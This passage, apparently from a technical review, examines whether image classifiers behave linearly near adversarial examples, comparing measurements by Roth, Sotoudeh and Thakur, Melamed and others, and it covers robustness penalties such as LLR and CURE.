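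The perturbations in this comparison changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a brightness level. But an enlarged image has 64 times as many values. The authors found that gradient norms grow roughly as √d, where d is the number of values, so the first-order effect should be up to eight times as large. The attack is therefore comparable to one of about 0.6% on an image of the original size, which is still only a fifth of 8/255.

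Some of this error may come from the loss saturating on confidently classified images rather than from the logits. A few images with a very large rise can also strongly affect an average over test images. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a loss that stays linear up to 8/255.

### The remainder as a function of distance

Roth and colleagues measured the remainder directly in the features of the last hidden layer. Their main network had seven convolutional layers with ReLUs, batch normalisation and max-pooling, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Clean accuracy was 93.5% with standard training and 83.6% with adversarial training, which used ten-step PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 1.75.

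They chose 1.75 because it was the smallest budget at which the attack made the standard network misclassify nearly every image. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has almost the same length (1.74).

Roth and colleagues trained two more networks without adversarial examples, instead penalising the *largest singular value*, the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For the Jacobian at an image, this is the largest first-order change in the features that a perturbation of length 1 can cause. *Data-dependent* spectral regularisation penalises this value for the Jacobian at the training images, while *global* spectral regularisation penalises it for each layer's weight matrix, regardless of the data. The data-dependent network reached a clean accuracy of 84.6% and the global one 81.5%.

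For each network, Roth and colleagues measured the length of the remainder at increasing distances from the image, along random and adversarial directions, and aggregated the results over 200 test images. The adversarially trained network and the one with the data-dependent penalty were much more linear than the standard network. Their error curves stayed flat out to a distance of about 1.75, even in the adversarial direction. Roth and colleagues concluded that the Jacobian at the image is a good approximation for these two networks throughout the training budget. They reached the same conclusion when they used ℓ∞ attacks to find the adversarial directions.

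The data-dependent network shows that a network can become this linear without adversarial training. Roth and colleagues prove that the two training methods are equivalent under certain conditions, including that the perturbations are small enough to stay inside a linear region. The global penalty barely changed the Jacobian's singular values, and the resulting network was not much more robust than the standard one.

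#### The largest singular value along the way

Roth and colleagues also tracked the largest singular value of the Jacobian as they moved away from an image. It became large around the images in the standard network and stayed low in the two robust networks, along both random and adversarial directions.

They estimated the Jacobian matrix by linear regression because building it one input value at a time was numerically unstable. They fixed the on/off state of every unit, which made the network linear, then ran randomly perturbed copies of the input through it and fitted a matrix to the outputs.

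The singular value and the remainder are related by a simple formula. Let t be the fraction of the way from x to x + z. The remainder is the average of

(J(x + tz) − J(x))z

over all t from 0 to 1. If the largest singular value never exceeds s along the way, then neither J(x + tz) nor J(x) can turn z into a vector longer than s‖z‖, so the remainder is at most 2s‖z‖ long. For s = 1 and a perturbation of length 1.75, the limit is 3.5.

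A low largest singular value therefore limits the error, but the error can still match or exceed the first-order change, because the Jacobian can become sensitive to different directions while its largest singular value stays the same. If the largest singular value rises from 1 to 5, however, the difference between the two Jacobians must have a largest singular value of at least 4. The growth in the standard network therefore proves that its Jacobian changes near the data, whereas the low values in the robust networks don't establish near-linearity without the error curves.

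On 2,000 test images, Roth and colleagues computed the cosine between the adversarial perturbation and the direction that the Jacobian at the image stretches most. The cosine fell in every network as the perturbation got stronger, which they attributed to the growing deviation from linearity. It was higher in the adversarially trained and data-dependent networks than in the standard and global ones.

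#### Which units switch

Roth and colleagues measured how many units switch by computing the fraction of activations that an input and its perturbed copy share. For test images, this fraction was higher in the adversarially trained and data-dependent networks than in the standard network, both under uniform noise and under attack.

Robust training made the networks more linear around natural images, but it made no difference when the noise experiment was repeated with inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space, which look like television static. Measuring only at random inputs would therefore have missed the effect.

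#### How much of the difference is scale

The error curves show absolute errors, which depend on the scale of the features. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values at the images themselves, so the first-order change also shrank.

If the remainder shrank only by the same factor, the linear approximation would be no more accurate in relative terms. Dividing each remainder by the length of J(x)z would show whether relative accuracy improved.

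The measurements of shared activations help somewhat because they do not depend on scale. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by the same positive number does not change when it switches. Fewer units switched in the robust networks, so at least part of the gain in linearity is probably real. The size of that part is unclear because the error also depends on how far each unit moves past its threshold and on the weights after it.

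### Random and FGSM directions at the same length

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared random and adversarial perturbations of the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once with PGD training. For each model, they measured the absolute error of the linear approximation of the loss, averaged over 512 test images. The adversarial perturbation came from FGSM with ε = 8/255. The random one changed each input value by +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability.

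The perturbation's ℓ2 length was varied by setting some of the changes to zero and leaving the others at full size. If a share k of the changes remains, the ℓ∞ size is still 8/255 but the ℓ2 length is 1.74√k. This differs from scaling down the whole perturbation evenly, and for a smooth loss the expected result can be calculated using the Hessian H.

The second-order error is half the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs of input values i and j. If each change zᵢ remains with probability k, both changes in a pair of different values remain with probability k². When the loss curves strongly along the FGSM direction, mostly because thousands of these pairs contribute terms of the same sign, the error shrinks as k². For a random corner, the terms from these pairs have random signs and cancel on average, leaving only the terms with i = j, whose sum shrinks as k.

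The table shows the results for three values of k. Each quantity is given as a fraction of its value for the full perturbation. For random corners, the first-order change is the root-mean-square value and the error is the signed average.

| Changes kept | ℓ2 length | FGSM, first-order change | FGSM, error | Random, first-order change | Random, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
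| 50% | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In this quadratic model, dropping three quarters of the changes in an FGSM perturbation halves its length and divides the error by 16. The same reduction divides the error by four for a random corner.

The measurements on the real networks agree with this, at least qualitatively. The error depended strongly on the ℓ2 length for both kinds of perturbation, even though the ℓ∞ size never changed. This dependence was stronger for FGSM, which also had a much higher error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same pattern in both the standard and the PGD-trained network.

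This result is the clearest evidence that the linear approximation of the loss fails sooner in an adversarial direction, because a difference in perturbation length cannot explain it. FGSM is also a fairly mild choice of adversarial direction, since an iterated attack can exploit the nonlinear remainder as well as the linear term.

The large FGSM error in the PGD-trained network can be consistent with the flat curves that Roth and colleagues found over the same distance. A robust network can be much more linear than a standard one and still have a larger error along FGSM directions than along random ones. The two experiments also measured different outputs, and only the loss includes the curvature of the softmax.

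The softmax alone can make the linear approximation of the loss much less accurate under FGSM than under a random perturbation. Consider a hypothetical two-class example in which both logits are exactly linear in the input and the correct logit exceeds the wrong one by 2. An FGSM perturbation lowers this margin by 3, while a random corner typically changes it by about 0.07, 44 times less. Under FGSM, the loss rises by 1.19, but its linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.36, an error of 0.83. This is more than 3,000 times the error for the random corner, which is about 0.00024.

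The relative errors also differ widely, from 2.3 times the first-order change for FGSM to only 3% of it for the random corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result therefore shows how badly a single gradient can predict the loss under attack, which is what matters for FGSM training. It does not show how much of the gap between random and adversarial directions is due to the network's logits. Repeating the experiment with the margin instead of the loss would show this.

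## How much the gradient changes along the way

The linear approximation fails because the gradient changes between x and x + z. Two papers measured this change directly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, reports that the gradient changed by more than 250% on average between an image and its FGSM example. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), reports very small changes along random directions and somewhat larger ones along the gradient, and concludes that networks are almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples occur. These results can both be right despite seeming to contradict each other, because the second paper tested only robust networks, and a large change in the gradient does not have to cause a large error in the output.

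### Cutting a line into linear pieces

Along a straight line through input space, a ReLU network is exactly linear between the points where its units switch. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds all these points.

For a single layer, finding where each pre-activation reaches zero takes one division per unit. Each pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so if it is a at the start and b at the end, it reaches zero at a fraction −a/(b − a) of the way. ExactLine keeps the fractions between 0 and 1 and sorts them.

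Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with an invented network of two ReLU units that scores loan applicants by age and income. The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. The first pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero one third of the way along the line. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. These crossings divide the line into three pieces.

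A deeper network needs the same calculation for every layer. The first layer is linear on each piece, so it maps the piece to another straight segment, and ExactLine then finds the next layer's breakpoints on that segment. Linear maps preserve ratios along a line, so a new breakpoint is easy to trace back to the input. Suppose the loan network had a second layer with a unit that takes the first output, subtracts the second and adds 1. Its pre-activation would be −3 at the start of the line, −1 and 2 at the two breakpoints, and 3 at the end. It would reach zero a third of the way through the middle piece, which is 4/9 of the way along the whole line.

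Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each window, add a breakpoint wherever a different value becomes the largest.

Computing a network's linear regions is more manageable along a line than over the whole input space, where their number can grow exponentially with the number of units. Along a line, a network with l ReLU layers of d units each has at most on the order of dˡ linear pieces, and usually far fewer, because most units never switch between active and inactive. ExactLine often took seconds to compute the pieces for networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour for large ImageNet networks with very large max-pooling layers.

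In a ReLU network, the input gradient, including its component perpendicular to the line, is constant within each piece that ExactLine finds, so computing it once per piece gives the gradient everywhere on the line.

### More pieces on the way to an FGSM example

Sotoudeh and Thakur first used ExactLine to test a strict version of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region, so the line between them is a single piece. They found multiple pieces. The slides for *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* report that even lines to randomly perturbed images often had thousands.

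This result refutes the strict version, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not need that version. They described the logits along an FGSM direction as piecewise linear, and their argument works as long as the slope stays roughly the same from piece to piece.

To compare directions, Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the number of pieces by the length of the line for each image, both on the line to the FGSM example and on a line to a random perturbation of the same size. For one photograph of a bird, they counted 213 pieces per unit of distance towards the FGSM example, which the network labelled a cat, and 129 in a random direction.

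*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* repeats this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks trained in three ways: on clean images, on PGD examples, and with DiffAI, which computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole set of perturbed inputs and trains on those bounds. The table gives the median ratios, with the range for the middle half of the images in brackets.

| Dataset and training | FGSM pieces ÷ random pieces | Standard network's pieces ÷ this network's, FGSM line | The same, random line |
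|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) | 0.80 (0.62–1.00) |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) | 2.50 (1.67–3.00) |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) | 1.51 (1.21–1.80) |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) | 3.43 (2.78–4.42) |

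On CIFAR-10, the FGSM line crossed clearly more pieces than the random line in all three networks. The difference was smaller on MNIST. Even in the standard network, the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random line for about a quarter of the MNIST images, and in the DiffAI network it crossed no more at the median.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also concluded that robust training makes networks more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces. The factor of five is the upper end for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, where the median was about 3.4. Adversarial training with PGD had a much weaker effect, and on MNIST the PGD-trained network even had more pieces than the standard one, by about 14% along FGSM lines and 25% along random lines.

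The number of pieces depends on how far the perturbation shifts individual units, not on how far it shifts the logit. The ratio of 1.78 can therefore be much smaller than the ratio for a linear logit, which an aligned perturbation of a small colour image shifts about 44 to 55 times as far as a random one. If thresholds are spread evenly, a unit's expected contribution to the error grows with the square of its shift, so a ratio of 1.78 corresponds to a contribution about 3.2 times as large. The number of pieces also doesn't show whether these contributions add up or cancel.

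### What a 250% change means

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the strict version is too strong, and that the linear explanation could still hold if the many pieces had similar gradients. They therefore measured the relative error between the gradient on each piece and the gradient at the image, and averaged it along the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average over all images was more than 250%.

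If the error is the norm of the difference between the two gradients, the gradient must also have become longer. A vector that only rotates can change by at most 200% of its length, which happens when it reverses. By the triangle inequality, an average change of 250% means the gradients along the way were on average at least 1.5 times as long as the one at the image. This fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that gradients at CIFAR-10 images were about half as large as those around them.

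However, the figure is hard to interpret more precisely because Sotoudeh and Thakur do not state which norm they used or which of their networks the average covers. They also give no median, and a few images with a tiny gradient at the start could dominate an average of ratios.

It is also unclear whether the gradient is that of a logit or of the loss. The paper describes the gradient at the image as the one FGSM uses, which would be the loss gradient, but only the logits have a constant gradient within a linear piece. The difference can be large for confident networks because the loss saturates. With two classes, if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.999 to 0.5 along the way, the loss gradient becomes 500 times as long, even if the margin between the logits is exactly linear.

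### Small changes in robust networks

Melamed and colleagues studied linearity because their attack, MALT, depends on it. To push an image into a wrong class, an attacker has to choose which class to target. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT considers the 100 highest and divides the gap between each class's logit and the predicted class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. If the network were linear, this ratio would be the exact ℓ2 distance from the image to the nearest point where the two classes tie. MALT then runs an iterated attack on the nine classes with the smallest ratios.

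Melamed and colleagues report that, on nine robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. It also found adversarial examples for up to 0.07% more of the images, and ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. Some of the additional successes came from targeting classes that AutoAttack never targeted, such as the one with the 52nd-highest logit.

So gradients computed once, at the original image, are good enough to rank the classes. This is only weak evidence for linearity, because even large errors may not change the ranking if they affect all classes similarly. The iterated attack that follows also recomputes its gradients at every step.

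#### The gradient in 100 steps

Melamed and colleagues also measured the relative gradient change itself in two robust networks, a convolutional network for CIFAR-100 and Swin-L, a vision transformer, for ImageNet. The perturbation budgets ε were 8/255 and 4/255, respectively, in the ℓ∞ norm. The random perturbation changed each input value by +ε or −ε with equal probability. The adversarial perturbation was the gradient at the image, scaled so that its largest entry was ε. They divided each perturbation into 100 equal steps and, at each step, recorded how much the gradient had changed from the previous step and from the original image.

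Along random directions, the gradient's change from one step to the next and its total change were both very small and varied little between images. Along the gradient, the change at each step was still very small, but these changes accumulated into a larger total, which varied a lot between images. Melamed and colleagues plot these averages without listing the values. Their text and the plot's caption differ on which panel shows which direction, and the results here follow the text.

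The relevant measure is the total change in the gradient along the path, because the change per step depends on how finely one divides the path. If each of 100 steps changes the gradient by 1% of its original length, the total change can be anything up to 100%. It is 100% if all the changes point the same way and about 10% if their directions are unrelated.

The two perturbations also differed in ℓ2 length, which makes the network look more linear along the gradient than it would at equal length. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-100 image has length 1.74. In a scaled gradient, only the largest entry reaches ε. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest of 3,072 is typically about 3.7 times the root-mean-square entry, so the scaled gradient has length of only about 0.47. The gradient therefore changed more along the adversarial direction even though that perturbation was only about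 a quarter as long. An FGSM perturbation, which changes every pixel by ε, would have been almost four times as long as the scaled gradient and probably caused a larger change.

#### Does the change depend on the input dimension?

Melamed and colleagues call a network almost linear at the *mesoscopic* scale, the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, if the relative gradient change goes to zero as the input dimension grows. They prove a restricted version of this property for two-layer networks.

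ImageNet inputs have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in CIFAR-100 inputs, but the average relative gradient change was nearly the same for both datasets. The researchers took this as a sign that near-linearity extends to adversarial directions, because the change did not grow with the input dimension.

Two networks are too few to establish such a trend, especially when they also differ in architecture, training data and perturbation budget. The ImageNet budget was half as large per pixel, but a random perturbation was still 3.5 times as long in the ℓ2 norm (6.09 compared with 1.74). Even if the gradient change stayed the same, that would not mean it goes to zero. The ImageNet result does add a measurement on a vision transformer.

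#### Logits on the way to an adversarial example

In another experiment, Melamed and colleagues compared the logits with their linear approximation at 100 points between an image and its adversarial example. In the examples they show, the real logits bent slightly but stayed close to the predicted straight lines. The plots show individual images and don't give an average error over the test set.

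The logits looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear in the adversarial directions of hard-to-attack images, and that these images cause the large variation along the gradient. If they are right, plots of typical successful attacks make the network look more linear than it is for the hardest images.

### Gradient error and output error

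For a single output, the remainder is the dot product of the gradient change and z, averaged over the path, so any part of the change at right angles to z has no effect on it.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5x₁x₂ is an extreme example. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the origin and (1, 5t) at the point (t, 0). Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the relative gradient change rises from 0 to 500% and averages 250%. But x₂ is zero along this path, so the output is x₁ and the linear approximation at the origin is exact.

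In a high-dimensional input space, the gradient can change a lot overall but only a little along a given path. Suppose the gradient at a small colour image with 3,072 input values changes by 250% of its original length, in a direction unrelated to the path. The part of this change along the path is typically 250%/√3,072, or about 4.5% of the original length. If the path follows the original gradient, the slope along it changes by only about 4.5%. Along a random path, the original slope is typically only about 1.8% of the gradient's length, so the same change is about 2.5 times the slope.

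Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded from their 250% figure that the tangent plane, or linear approximation, is not particularly good between an image and its FGSM example. The figure alone does not support this, because they do not report how much of the gradient's change lay along the path. The remainder would have been easier to compute than the gradient error, since it needs only the gradient at the image and the outputs at both ends of the path.

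Still, the gradient's change was probably not almost entirely at right angles to the path. The loss gradient often points in a direction of strong curvature, so a step along it tends to change the slope in that direction. Simon-Gabriel et al. and Roth et al. also measured large errors in the output itself.

It is safer to infer accurate linear predictions from small gradient changes than the reverse. The remainder is at most the length of z times the average size of the gradient change. If z points along the gradient, the first-order change is the length of z times the length of the gradient, so the error relative to that change is at most the average relative gradient change. For example, if the gradient changes by 20% on average, the linear approximation is off by at most 20% of the change it predicts. The small changes that Melamed and colleagues found along the gradient therefore imply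 accurate predictions over the same distance, for the output whose gradient they measured.

This guarantee is about 55 times weaker along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, because the typical first-order change is 55 times smaller. A 5% change in the gradient could then cause an error of up to 2.8 times the typical first-order change, but the error would be that large only if the entire gradient change lined up with the path.

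### How sharply the pieces bend

The number of linear pieces along a path does not measure how much the slope changes between them. If a path has 1,000 pieces with slopes between 0.99 and 1.01, the change in output always stays within about 2% of what the first slope predicts. But a single breakpoint close to the image can cause a large error if the slope jumps there.

Another experiment in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* suggests that most breakpoints matter little over longer distances. For three networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur examined the straight line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image. These lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces. To measure how much each pixel mattered for a classification, they averaged the gradient over the whole line and multiplied each entry by the change in that pixel. They computed this exactly from all the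 pieces, then estimated it from evenly spaced samples. Excluding a few images that needed more than 1,000 samples, about 92, 92 and 223 samples were enough on average to get within 5% of the exact result.

Either neighbouring pieces have similar gradients or their differences largely average out. The experiment shows that a network can have thousands of pieces and still behave fairly regularly. But these lines are much longer than an adversarial perturbation, so the results do not indicate how sharply the network bends close to an image.

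### Standard and robust networks

The results most likely conflict because the two papers tested different kinds of network. Melamed and colleagues took all their networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They acknowledge that multi-step attacks had already shown that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale, and they leave open whether near-linearity depends on robustness. Sotoudeh and Thakur included standard networks, though their 250% figure may combine them with robust ones.

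This explanation is an inference, because neither paper measured the relative gradient change separately in standard and robust networks. The piece counts support it for DiffAI and for PGD training on CIFAR-10, and the output errors reported by Roth and colleagues support it more directly. A conclusive test would apply the same perturbations to a standard and a robust network of the same architecture, and measure how much the whole gradient and its component along the path change in each.

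### Gradients around images that are already adversarial

In *On Trace of PGD-like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) expected a network to behave more linearly around an adversarial example than around a clean image, and used this to detect attacks. Their result seems to favour the linear explanation.

Their method runs an iterated gradient attack on an image that may already be adversarial. Such an attack requires the correct class, which a detector doesn't have, so the method uses the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Strong attacks tend to make the correct class the least likely one, so on an adversarial example this continues the original attack. The method computes the gradients of the logits at each step, calculates the cosine between the gradients at every pair of steps, and keeps the results for the logit with the highest average cosine. A cosine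 of 1 means that the gradient points in the same direction at both steps.

Zhou and Patel found that gradients became more consistent over the course of an attack that started from a clean image. When the attack started from an image that an attacker had already perturbed, the gradients were more consistent from the start, and their consistency increased with the strength of the original perturbation, up to 16/255. This pattern appeared in two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 on ImageNet) and in a Swin transformer on ImageNet.

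The effect was weak at smaller budgets. When the detector was given the perturbation size, it found 32% of the adversarial examples at 8/255 and 79% at 16/255 for ResNet-18, 21% and 92% for ResNet-152, and 77% and 98% for the transformer. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of clean images. At 4/255, it found none of the adversarial examples for ResNet-18 and fewer than 14% for the other two networks.

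Zhou and Patel found this pattern only when the attack used for probing matched the original one in its norm, its loss function and the class it worked on. Random noise gave no stable pattern. Their result therefore shows that gradients keep a more constant direction when the same attack continues, not that the network is more linear in every direction around an adversarial example. The cosine also does not measure changes in the gradient's length, which can cause a large output error even if its direction stays the same.

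This is compatible with a large gradient change on the way from the clean image. Suppose an attack's path has length 1, and the loss has a slope of 1 for the first tenth of the path and 10 from there to well beyond the adversarial example. The loss is then linear along the path around the adversarial example, but it rises by 9.1 on the way there, while the gradient at the clean image predicts a rise of 1. The linear explanation depends on the gradient at the clean image, and Zhou and Patel's measurements around adversarial examples do not test how far that gradient remains accurate.

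## Why robust training makes networks more linear

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attack can find within the perturbation budget, with no explicit term for linearity. That loss can be high because the gradient at the image is large, or because the loss curves upwards on the way to the perturbed image. Training against a strong attack therefore tends to reduce both the gradient and the curvature. Researchers have also penalised non-linearity directly, and the resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained networks of the same period. But these penalties also shrink the gradients, so it is hard to tell how much linearity alone contributes to robustness.

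### A bound on the rise in the loss

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define γ as the largest remainder that any perturbation z within the budget can cause:

γ = max |L(x+z) − L(x) − g·z|,

where L is the loss and g is its input gradient at x. The change in the loss is the first-order change plus the remainder, so every allowed perturbation satisfies

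|L(x+z) − L(x)| ≤ |g·z| + γ.

If the largest first-order change within the budget is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, no attack within the budget can raise the loss by more than 0.5. An image with a clean loss of 0.1 then has a loss of at most 0.6 under attack. This is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the correct class keeps a probability above one half and the network's answer cannot change.

A small gradient and a small γ are therefore enough for robustness. To explain why adversarial training reduces both, we must also show that a large gradient or a large γ leads to a large worst-case loss. This holds in the quadratic approximation if the loss curves upwards in every direction. The perturbations z and −z then have the same non-negative remainder, ½zᵀHz, and opposite first-order changes. An attacker can choose the sign that makes the first-order change add to the remainder, so the worst-case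 rise is at least as large as both the largest first-order change and γ. Training that lowers the worst-case rise to 0.1 must lower both of these to 0.1 or less.

The curvature from the softmax is never negative, so assuming upward curvature is reasonable for that part. Where the loss curves downwards, the remainder after the linear approximation is negative, so the curvature doesn't help an attacker. Adversarial training then puts little direct pressure on the network to remove this curvature, which can even lower the training loss if the training attack is weak.

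Qin and colleagues measured γ while training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. γ was on the order of 10 when PGD took one or two steps per training example, and on the order of 0.1 when it took four or more. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with four, eight and sixteen steps had about 46% accuracy, and those trained with one or two steps had 0%.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

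Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the *operator norm* of the Jacobian J at each training image. This norm is the largest output change, measured in the ℓq norm, that a perturbation of ℓp size 1 can cause in the linear approximation:

‖J‖ₚ,q = max ‖Jv‖q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1.

If both norms are Euclidean, it is the largest singular value.

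The theorem has three conditions. Every perturbed image within the budget must lie in the same linear region as the clean image. The attack must maximise ‖f(x+z) − f(x)‖q, the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞. The attack's step size must tend to infinity.

Inside one linear region, f(x+z) − f(x) equals Jz, where J is the network's Jacobian at x. The attack therefore maximises ‖Jz‖q over perturbations z of p-norm ε, and the maximum is ε‖J‖ₚ,q. Adding this maximum to the ordinary training loss penalises the operator norm of J.

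The condition on the step size makes the two search procedures match as well. In the Euclidean case, the gradient of ‖Jz‖ with respect to z points along JᵀJz. After a very long step in that direction, the previous z no longer matters, and moving back to the edge of the budget gives

z ← ε JᵀJz / ‖JᵀJz‖.

This is the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the largest singular value. Each iteration multiplies the component of z along each singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, then rescales the result. Suppose J has singular values 3 and 1, and z starts with components of 0.1 along the first singular vector and 1 along the second. The ratio of the first component to the second is 0.9 after one step, 8.1 after two and about 73 after three. For some other pairs of norms, such as p = ∞ and q = 2, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. By the theorem, the two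 procedures still match in those cases, but neither is guaranteed to find the true maximum.

Real attacks behave much as this account predicts. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular vectors of the Jacobian and progressively less with the others. This held for every training method they tried.

They also compared the two kinds of training, setting the strength of the Jacobian penalty so that the penalised network matched the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained one. The two methods then gave equal robustness across a range of perturbation sizes, for both the seven-layer network and a 28-layer wide residual network.

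#### How far the theorem reaches

The first condition fails at realistic budgets because the line from an image to its perturbed copy usually crosses many linear pieces. Roth and colleagues expect the equivalence to hold approximately as long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant within the budget. Their evidence is that the error curves of their two robust networks stayed flat up to the training budget. This supports the equivalence for the finished networks, but the Jacobian may have varied much more earlier in training.

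Most adversarial training also uses the cross-entropy loss instead of a distance between logits. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). An attack looks for a perturbation that moves the logits in that direction, which need not be the direction in which they move most easily. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which trains networks on the directions that a single linear region amplifies most, acknowledges this difference. It adds that PGD can follow the loss from one linear region into another, which is not possible with a description of only one region.

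The theorem accounts for a smaller Jacobian but not for a smaller remainder, because a network is exactly linear inside a linear region both before and after training. Roth and colleagues describe a second version of their penalty that does take the remainder into account. It penalises the actual change in the logits over a finite distance, ‖f(x+εv) − f(x)‖², where v is the top singular vector. They found this version slightly more stable numerically.

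### Penalising the largest remainder

*Local linearity regularisation* (LLR), the method that Qin and colleagues derived from their bound, trains a network to minimise

L(x) + λγ + μ|g·z*|,

where z* is the perturbation with the largest remainder, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. For each batch of images, the algorithm starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It takes a few gradient steps that increase the remainder, moving back inside the budget after each one, and then uses the result as z* to update the weights. The search thus looks for the point where the linear approximation is worst, whereas PGD looks for the point where the loss is highest. Because the method needs a smooth loss, Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus.

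"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" compared local linearity regularisation (LLR) on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and CURE, which penalises curvature. The network was a 40-layer wide residual network with softplus units. A weaker attack repeated FGSM for 20 steps. The strongest attack targeted every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

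| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack, 8/255 | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

From the weaker attack to the strongest, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with LLR and 8.1 with adversarial training. LLR's smaller drop is expected if it makes the loss more linear.

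On 1,000 ImageNet test images, with a budget of 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its search needed two steps instead of 30, which cut the training time on the same hardware from 36 hours to 7. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6% accuracy, and LLR had a much lower clean accuracy (51.2% against 64.1%).

Some later penalties take less computation. ELLE, as *SORA* (2026) describes it, picks two random points within the budget and a third point on the line between them. It penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the other two. This takes three evaluations of the loss and no input gradients. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty on the remainder to single-step adversarial training.

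### Penalising changes in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues arrived at their curvature penalty by studying what adversarial training does to an existing network. They took a standard ResNet-18 and trained it on adversarial examples for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data). This sharply reduced the large eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38% under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, these figures rose to 61% and 56.9%. The gap between the two attacks, which is a sign of curvature, fell from 38 percentage points to 4.

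They then worked out how curvature affects the distance to a wrong answer if the loss is quadratic. Let c be the rise in the loss that it takes to change the answer, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

This is the exact distance if the gradient lies along the top eigenvector. With c = 1 and a gradient of norm 1, the distance is 1 for a linear loss, 0.5 for a curvature of 4 and 0.25 for a curvature of 24. For a fixed gradient, more upward curvature brings adversarial examples closer.

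*Curvature regularisation* (CURE) minimises

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x+hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where z is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1 and h is the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. One could penalise the curvature in random directions instead, but only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient points towards the largest, so the gradient's sign is a more efficient choice. The penalty needs two gradient computations per update, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

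Twenty epochs of CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wide residual network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. CURE lowered clean accuracy from about 95% to 81% for the ResNet-18 and 83% for the wide network. The ResNet-18's eigenvalues after CURE were very similar to those of the adversarially trained one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE may still be less robust than adversarial training because its second-order penalty misses higher-order effects, or because λ and h were poorly chosen.

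### Compared with current robust models

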